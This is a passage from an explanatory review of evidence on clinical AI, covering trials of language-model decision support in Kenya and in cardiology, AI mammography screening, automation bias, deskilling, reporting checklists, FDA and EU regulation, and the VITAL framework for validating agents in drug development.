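| Treat everyone | Patients with a good outlook | Harm | Benefit |
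| Treat no one | Patients with a good outlook | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat everyone | Patients at high risk | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat no one | Patients at high risk | Harm | Benefit |

They intend this for reviewing models that hospitals introduced without a proper evaluation, not for new ones. Few hospitals treat everyone or no one, and the AUC can also fall because the patients have changed. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest recording how often clinicians follow a model's advice. If clinicians usually follow it and accuracy falls, successful treatment is a plausible cause. If they ignore it, the hospital should look for another explanation.

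### Predicting an outcome and estimating what treatment would do

The cancer centre needed to know which patients would live longer because of radiotherapy, but its model only estimated survival under the care patients were then receiving, which included radiotherapy. Estimated survival was 60% for slow-growing tumours and 40% for fast-growing ones. To choose a treatment, the centre also needed to know survival without radiotherapy, which was 60% and 20% respectively. The treatment effect is the difference, which is zero for slow-growing tumours and 20 percentage points for fast-growing ones.

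*Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) distinguishes counterfactual prediction, which estimates the outcome under one specified treatment policy, from estimating the contrast between two policies. The phrase "without treatment" also needs to be defined. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) distinguishes a patient's risk if untreated from the risk under a strategy of "do nothing". The two may differ for someone who already takes a statin, since doing nothing could leave that person on the drug.

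Randomised trials provide the best data for such models, because chance decides who gets the treatment. In ordinary records, doctors may give a drug mainly to the sickest patients, so treated patients may die more often than untreated ones even if the drug helps. One correction weights each patient by the inverse of the probability of receiving the treatment they got. If 80% of severely ill patients receive the drug, each treated patient counts 1.25 times and each untreated patient five times, so both groups represent all the severely ill patients. This works only if the records contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome.

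Such models are also harder to test, since no patient is both treated and untreated. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* deals with this by calculating when people on statins would have had the event if they had not taken the drugs, so the test depends partly on what the researchers assume about statins.

Software that accurately estimates a treatment effect may still not benefit patients, because clinicians may modify its recommendation or a patient may never receive the treatment the clinician chose. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) points out that the same model and threshold can therefore lead to different outcomes in different places, so a comparison of "model-guided care" with "usual care" has to specify how staff will respond to the model. Many fields have no such comparison. *Risk prediction models for enteral feeding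 intolerance in critically ill patients*, a systematic review, found no study that tested whether acting on the models improved care.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Researchers can measure the effect on patients by randomly assigning some clinicians to use the software and others to work without it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, did this at 16 Penda Health clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma, see most patients there. A tool built on GPT-4o read what the officer typed into the record and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice.

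The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. The researchers randomised officers rather than patients because an officer cannot realistically switch between working with and without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care or having a missed diagnosis. Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool judged each case.

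Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it, an odds ratio of 1.08, slightly against the tool. Adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), in the tool's favour.

The two results can point in opposite directions because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients with the tool and 24 without, while another contributed 90 with it and 585 without. The table uses invented numbers for two clinics to show how this imbalance could reverse a comparison.

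| Clinic | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| A, with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 90 of 3,000 (3%) |
| B, with healthier patients | 30 of 3,000 (1%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
| Both | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic with more failures. Adjustment compares similar patients, so 0.77 is the better estimate. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. This adds less evidence than it seems to, because their statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

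Neither result shows that the tool reduced treatment failure. The interval runs from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily miss a smaller benefit.

Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the consultations rated the notes higher when officers had the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.7 times as high. But officers could copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of this improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. Correct use of antibiotics did not differ detectably.

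### Cardiologists with and without AMIE

A randomised trial of software can leave patient care unchanged. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 107 patients whom Stanford had already seen for suspected inherited heart disease. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed each case, one with help from AMIE, a medical system built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Specialists then compared the two assessments without knowing which one had been made with AMIE.

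| Specialists' judgement | With AMIE | Without AMIE |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred assessment (20.6% were ties) | 46.7% | 32.7% |
| Contained a clinically significant error | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Left out important content | 17.8% | 37.4% |

O'Sullivan and colleagues give a p-value of 0.02 for the overall preference, but they used a test for two separate samples, although both percentages come from the same 107 choices. The specialists preferred AMIE's help in 50 cases and no help in 35. A sign test on those 85 cases gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the preference could be due to chance. The results for errors and omissions are stronger, because the researchers analysed them with a test for paired data.

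The cardiologists also reported that AMIE had probably made up something clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. They could usually correct it by questioning the system. Since no patient's treatment depended on the assessments, the trial can't show whether fewer errors in them would improve patients' health. O'Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge this and did not consider language models ready for live care.

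### Mammography in Sweden

The best evidence of benefit comes from a more limited use of AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on the MASAI trial, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or screening with AI. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, according to Lund University, two radiologists read only the highest-scoring mammograms, one read the rest, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

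Sánchez (2026) summarises the earlier results in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinicians' reasoning. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so Gommers and colleagues counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. Finding more harmless cancers would not reduce that number.

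There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 is just within that margin. Because the confidence interval includes 1, the result does not show that AI reduced interval cancers.

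Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5% while specificity stayed at 98.5%. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, so finding more harmless cancers also raises it, which makes the rise weaker evidence of benefit. If the rate of interval cancers had stayed at 1.76 and every extra cancer had been harmless, sensitivity would still have risen to 6.4/(6.4 + 1.76), or 78%. The trial establishes that radiologists could do far less reading without a large increase in missed cancers, but it did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

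### Accepting wrong advice and ignoring right advice

Radiologists in MASAI still made the decisions, and people who work with software can develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

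| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The effect on patients would depend on how often the software is wrong. If it were wrong in 5% of cases and readers reacted as they did here, the inexperienced group would lose 3 percentage points of accuracy overall and the very experienced group nearly 2. Readers might check real software less carefully if it were wrong so rarely, or more carefully if a patient's health depended on it.

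Software can also mislead readers by failing to flag a cancer. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez cites, ten British screening readers examined 60 cases. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. Training may not be enough to prevent such errors. In another trial, all 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, but those given deliberately flawed advice still reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training helped.

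Doctors also reject good advice. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 doctors difficult written cases of kidney disease. Those in the AI group answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise. Their three leading diagnoses included the right one in 57.5% of cases, compared with 37.2% for doctors without AI. GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%. In 178 cases the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, but doctors corrected their answers in only 85 of them.

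Only one of 69 correct first answers became wrong after the doctor saw a bad suggestion. About a quarter of all first answers were correct, so the 69 appear to include all of them, even those where GPT-5 agreed with the doctor. If so, far fewer than 69 correct answers were followed by a wrong suggestion, which makes the result less reassuring than it sounds.

Under-use may also have limited the effect in Kenya. Experts reviewed the tool's advice in 1,000 consultations with a red alert and considered 92% of it safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these consultations and not at all in 23%. One possible compromise, from the nephrology trial, is for doctors to commit to an answer before they see the software's. They can then compare the two, but the trial did not test whether the order matters.

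### Skills that fade without practice

Clinicians who rely on software may perform worse without it. Sánchez found only one study that measured this directly. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors working without AI found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

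All 19 doctors were experienced, which makes the fall more worrying. But the study had no comparison group, and doctors may have used AI for different kinds of patients once they had the choice. Seasonal variation, a change in referrals or a heavier workload could also explain part of the difference. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to several months with or without AI and then test all of them without it.

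Loss of skill could also distort trials of the software. Randomised trials have found that AI raises adenoma detection, in one case from 40.4% to 54.8%. If the doctors in a future trial already use AI every day, those assigned to work without it may do worse than they once did. The trial would then overstate how much AI helps a doctor who never depended on it.

### What trials cost and how to cope with new models

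Trials need more patients when the outcome is rare. The Kenyan trial aimed for 9,000 patients to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Detecting an odds ratio of 0.77 would take about 40,000, with similar allowances for patients who share a clinical officer. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting modest differences in outcomes such as hospital admission or death would take more than 100,000.

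A smaller experiment can at least test whether predictions affect outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, propose giving people random predictions and comparing what happens. If *a* and *b* are the outcome rates after a positive and a negative prediction, the number needed in each group is about

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

For rates of 30% and 20%, this comes to 144 people per group, and for 22% and 20%, nearly 3,200. At these sizes the test would detect the difference only about half the time. Raising that to 80% takes roughly twice as many people. The simple version also misses effects that help some people and harm others equally. The greater obstacle is ethical. A doctor who acts on a random prediction may give the wrong treatment, so the method suits decisions where either option is acceptable.

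Balcarcel and colleagues note that a trial can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. MASAI recruited women in 2021 and 2022 and published its interval-cancer results in 2026. The Kenyan trial recruited all its patients in under three months, but GPT-4o was already an old model when the results appeared. Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for one point in time.

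Researchers can test the new version on stored data, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* did for the mammography software. Version 1.7, which MASAI used, gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and version 2.1 gave it to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%, so the upgrade gives little reason to expect fewer interval cancers than in the trial. This check works best when software only sorts images. For software that writes advice, stored data can show how the advice has changed but not how clinicians would respond to it.

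Another approach is to randomise access to a service that includes updates. The trial then estimates the effect of having the current version, under stated rules for replacing it. Similarly, a study of version 2 of the Epic model evaluated a method of local tuning rather than one fixed model. Researchers have to record which version each patient's clinician used, as the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline expects. If a major update arrives halfway through, they can compare the results before and after it, although each half has fewer patients.

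Hospitals that intend to install the software everywhere can still randomise the order in which sites receive it. In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the software and switches at a randomly chosen time. Sánchez describes a trial of this kind in four American-style comprehensive stroke centres, where software that detected blocked arteries and alerted the team cut the time to treatment by about 11 minutes among 243 patients. Upgrades can be tested the same way, with some sites receiving the new version a few months before the others. The analysis has to allow for changes over time, because more patients receive the software in the later months, when care may have improved for other reasons.

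## Reporting standards and regulation

Most of the safeguards described so far are voluntary. A team can skip a grouped split or a silent trial, and readers may never find out. Journals can make a safeguard expected by requiring authors to report it, and regulators can make it a condition of selling a product.

### REFORMS

REFORMS is a reporting checklist for machine-learning-based science in any field, with 32 items in eight modules (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023, *reforms*). Nineteen researchers from computer science, mathematics, and the social and biomedical sciences agreed on it. They started from the steps of a typical study and three existing checklists, discussed a draft online, cut items that would apply to few studies, and separately marked unclear ones.

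| Module | What one of its items covers |
|---|---|
| Study goals | The population that the claim is about |
| Computational reproducibility | The exact version of the code |
| Data quality | Why the data represent that population |
| Preprocessing | Which samples the team excluded, and why |
| Modelling | Why the baselines make a fair comparison |
| Data leakage | How the team dealt with duplicates and related records |
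| Metrics and uncertainty | Confidence intervals and how the team calculated them |
| Generalisability | Where the team does not expect the findings to hold |

Kapoor and Narayanan had criticised earlier checklists for not addressing leakage, and the leakage module covers much of the same material as their model info sheets. No item deals directly with confounding by hospital or batch. A team could answer every question honestly without discovering that its pneumonia detector was recognising the hospital.

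### Three checklists for medicine

TRIPOD+AI is a reporting checklist for studies that develop or test a clinical prediction model. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024, *TRIPOD+AI statement*) began with 65 candidate items and surveyed experts twice, with 170 and then 200 people responding. They generally kept items that at least 70% of respondents supported, and a smaller group settled the final list of 27 at a meeting. A study can meet the checklist even if its methods were poor, as long as the team reports them. For example, a team that tested its model only on the training data could comply by saying so, and readers would then know to distrust the score.

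*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is for people judging a prediction model, such as reviewers or a hospital considering a purchase. It has 34 questions, 16 about how the team built the model and 18 about how the team tested it. They cover whether the team avoided leakage, repeated every modelling step within cross-validation, and defined the outcome appropriately. An assessor can answer them only if the paper gives enough detail. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version, partly because the reviewers expected the new one to reveal mostly missing information rather than demonstrated bias.

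CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, adds 14 AI items to the standard checklist for randomised trials, covering details such as the software version, the skills users needed and how the output affected decisions. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the items omit the standing instructions and settings given to a language model, although both can change its advice.

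The table shows an item from each checklist with invented answers.

| Item | Poor answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| REFORMS 6b: related or duplicate records in the training and test data | "We split the recordings at random." | "The 200 recordings came from 40 people. We kept each person's recordings in one fold and found no duplicates." |
| TRIPOD+AI 23a: performance with confidence intervals, including key subgroups | "The model had an AUC of 0.81." | "The AUC was 0.81 (95% interval 0.78 to 0.84) overall and 0.72 (0.61 to 0.83) in patients under 40." |
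| PROBAST+AI 2.4: whether the inputs would be available when the model is used | "Yes. They all come from the patient record." | "No. They include antibiotic orders, which doctors often place because they already suspect sepsis." |
| CONSORT-AI 5(i): version of the software | "Clinicians used an AI chatbot." | "Clinicians used version 2.1, as in our earlier accuracy study. Version 2.2 replaced it on 10 May. We list the changes and report each period separately." |

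### How closely papers follow the checklists

*Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions with the CONSORT-AI* examined 65 trials and found a median concordance of 90% with the reporting checklist. Only 10 trials reported using the checklist, and 3 of the 52 journals endorsed or required it. Many papers did not state the software version or whether others could obtain the software or its code.

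Ko and colleagues found much larger gaps in 74 reports of trials of generative AI, nearly all of them testing language models.

| Item | Reports with a complete answer |
|---|---|
| Access to the software or its code | 31 of 74 |
| Errors the software made | 27 of 74 |
| Version of the software | 17 of 74 |
| Which input data were eligible | 3 of 73 |
| Handling of poor or missing input data | 0 of 72 |

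In the scoring, an item counted only if the report answered every question under it. For the version item, these questions included whether earlier studies had used the same version and whether it changed during the trial. The other 57 reports may have named a version and still missed the item. Some items also suit image-reading software better than chatbots. For example, a minimum image resolution does not apply to typed questions.

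Studies of prediction models often report the measures that make a model look good and omit others. According to *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, reviewers could extract an AUC or similar figure from 64 of 75 studies of sepsis in intensive care, but only 38 studies reported calibration and only three reported a prospective evaluation. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that average adherence to reporting guidelines was 28% for machine-learning studies, scored against TRIPOD+AI, and 38% for conventional studies, scored against the older TRIPOD. Part of the gap may come from the difference in checklists.

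External validation is rarer still. In *Show and tell*, Marconi and Cabitza (2025) searched nine leading medical informatics journals from 2010 to 2023 and found it in 3.7% of papers on machine learning. They searched titles, abstracts and keywords, so they would have missed papers that mentioned external validation only in the main text. Of the 239 papers they found, 232 came from the last five years, which suggests the practice is spreading.

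### Whether checklists change research

The most encouraging evidence comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Kapoor and colleagues report that about half of the papers submitted in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce their results. The figure rose above 75% after the conference introduced a checklist in 2019 that recommended sharing both. There was no comparison group, and code sharing may have been increasing anyway.

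*Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality* (Singh, 2025) compared abstracts of orthopaedic prediction studies from the 18 months before TRIPOD+AI with those from the 18 months after.

| Reported in the abstract | Before (214 abstracts) | After (308 abstracts) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance measure | 96.7% | 98.4% |
| Numbers of participants and outcomes | 32.7% | 39.9% |
| Confidence intervals or similar | 18.7% | 16.6% |
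| Study registration | 0.5% | 1.0% |

None of these changes was statistically significant. The 95% interval for the change in reporting of confidence intervals runs from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a rise of about 5, so a large improvement is unlikely. For reporting of participants and outcomes, it runs from a fall of 1 point to a rise of 16, so a useful improvement is possible. Many of the later studies had probably started before TRIPOD+AI appeared, and one person scored all the abstracts. Singh cites earlier research in which mandatory checklists and enforcement by editors worked better than publishing guidance alone.

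These studies measured what papers reported, not whether the papers had fewer errors. A stronger test would randomly assign submitted papers to a mandatory checklist or the usual review, then have experts inspect the code from both groups for leakage. Until someone runs such a trial, the best reason to expect checklists to improve research is that they can indirectly help others find errors by encouraging code sharing. Kapoor and Narayanan could find the errors in the civil-war papers only because the code was available.

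### The case against checklists

Authors can satisfy a checklist without providing anything useful. TRIPOD+AI requires them to say whether their data are available, and "available on request" is an acceptable answer. Kapoor and colleagues cite a survey of 1,792 papers whose authors promised data on request. For 1,669 of those papers (93%), the authors did not provide the data.

The checklists also overlap. Collins and colleagues list eight for healthcare studies that use machine learning, and Ko and colleagues mention others for language models. A team that builds a model to read scans and then tests it in a trial could need CLAIM (a checklist for medical imaging), TRIPOD+AI and CONSORT-AI. All three include similar questions about the data, but word them differently.

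More basically, authors cannot report an error they have not noticed. A team that selects features before splitting its data, and sees nothing wrong with that, will state in good faith that it kept the training and test data separate. According to Princeton University, Arvind Narayanan said the purpose of REFORMS was to "keep honest people honest", which is a more modest aim than catching every mistake. REFORMS does require a justification rather than a tick, so a reviewer may spot the error in the team's description. If the description does not reveal the error, someone has to read the code to find it.

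Checking code takes time. Kapoor and colleagues describe two editors who tried to reproduce all 12 papers in a special issue on predicting children's life outcomes. After 13 months and dozens of emails, they had reproduced 7. The AI analysts described earlier could reduce this work.

Cabitza and colleagues want leading journals to set standards for the research itself, including external validation on large independent datasets and tests in varied clinical settings. These standards would exclude many weak papers, but also well-conducted studies of models meant for a single hospital.

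### Rules in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can demand evidence that a journal reviewer never sees. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The draft sets out a credibility framework with seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will do and what other evidence will bear on the question.
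3. Assess the risk, based on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for that use.

Like design-aware validation, the framework starts from the model's intended use. For example, a company might use a model to decide which trial participants can go home after a dose of a drug with a dangerous side effect. The company needs much stronger evidence if the model alone decides than if every participant also stays under observation. The draft does not cover the use of AI to discover drugs.

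In December 2024, the FDA finalised guidance on pre-agreed changes to AI in medical devices. A manufacturer submits a plan describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This helps with software that changes faster than trials can follow, but the safeguard depends on the quality of the agreed test. If the test data leak into training, a worse model could pass.

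Some decision-support software falls outside device regulation. Under a 2016 law, it must meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision.
- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

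The FDA's 2022 guidance treated software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a medical device. In January 2026 the agency relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. The fourth condition, that clinicians can check the advice, provides little protection if they don't check it, as in the experiments on automation bias. FDA guidance does not bind companies as a law does, and the agency may have revised these documents since January 2026.

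### Rules in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding law and will require providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, keep technical documents and logs, allow human oversight and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. Their training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, so an assessor could reject a model tested on the wrong population. But the Act sets no minimum AUC or sensitivity, so its effect will depend on technical standards and on how strictly assessors apply them.

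These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws. The listed uses include the triage of emergency patients, and the covered products included medical devices when the EU adopted the Act in 2024. Manufacturers must still comply with the EU's separate law on medical devices in the meantime.

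### What the rules leave uncovered

Moons and colleagues describe the use of prediction models in healthcare as largely unregulated. Research agents face even fewer rules. The AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and regulators do not normally review scientific papers. None of the four checklists requires the complete research agent logs that Luo and colleagues want disclosed.

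Drug companies also use agents for work that regulators may later inspect, such as planning a trial. In *VITAL*, Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026) compared existing rules and standards, including the AI Act and joint principles from the FDA and the European Medicines Agency. They found that these documents covered intended use, data quality and monitoring well, but did not specify how to limit an agent's freedom to act, control its access to tools or reconstruct its steps. Most of the team work for AstraZeneca, IQVIA or NVIDIA, which have a commercial interest in how regulators fill these gaps.

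### The VITAL proposal

VITAL is a framework for validating agents in drug development. It has four layers:

1. Define the agent's task, the data it may use, the actions it must not take and the level of risk.
2. Set up controls, such as approved data sources, restricted permissions and logs.
3. Test the agent's behaviour at each step as well as its final answer.
4. Document the evidence, and list the changes that would require new tests.

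Testing the steps matters because a plausible answer can follow from an earlier mistake. For example, one part of an agent may correctly read a trial's requirements and another may retrieve each hospital's recruitment record. If the agent then loses the information about which hospitals currently have room for a trial, its ranking of the hospitals will be misleading, and a person who sees only the ranking is unlikely to notice. Burugupalli and colleagues therefore count human review as effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent harm.

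The amount of testing depends on a risk score:

R = A × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

*A* runs from 1, for an agent that only retrieves information, to 10, for one that changes its own decision rules. It should reflect what the agent could do if its controls failed, not only what its operators intend. The other three factors start at 1 and rise as the agent's actions become harder to undo, harder to explain or more likely to affect patients. A score below 5 is low risk, 5 to 10 moderate, 10 to 20 high, 20 to 35 very high, and above 35 critical.

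Burugupalli and colleagues scored four uses, then repeated the calculation with smaller multipliers.

| Agent's task | Calculation | Score and category | Category with smaller multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank sites for a trial | 5.5 × 1 × 1.25 × 1 | 6.9, moderate | Moderate |
| Analyse how common a disease is and how doctors treat it | 8 × 1 × 1 × 1.25 | 10.0, high | Moderate |
| Explain slow recruitment and suggest remedies | 6 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 | 11.7, high | Moderate |
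| Compare possible trial designs | 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 | 30.4, very high | High |

Three of the four categories changed, so a company could reduce its testing burden by choosing smaller multipliers. The team acknowledges that the values are illustrative and recommends that each organisation set its own. That would make scores from different companies hard to compare, and a regulator would need to set the values or at least review them.

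The formula also understates some dangers. Even with the highest multipliers, an agent that only retrieves information would score 6.75 (1 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 3), although retrieving a wrong dose for a patient could be fatal. VITAL therefore sets minimum risk categories that override the score. Any use that directly affects patient care is rated at least very high risk, and critical if the agent can also act on its own.

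The proposed tests for the site-ranking agent include missing and conflicting data, changes to the ranking criteria, expert review and comparison with past decisions. Comparison with past decisions has the same weakness as training a referral tool on old referrals, so a better standard would be how well the chosen sites later recruited.

Two of the four examples are based on real AstraZeneca systems, and the other two are illustrations. None shows how many faults VITAL would find that ordinary software testing would miss. Burugupalli and colleagues plan to study this over 12 to 18 months with three to five agents at AstraZeneca and IQVIA. They may measure whether independent assessors assign the same risk category, how long validation takes, and what share of pre-specified faults the tests detect. Both companies helped to develop VITAL, so a test by an outside organisation would be more convincing.
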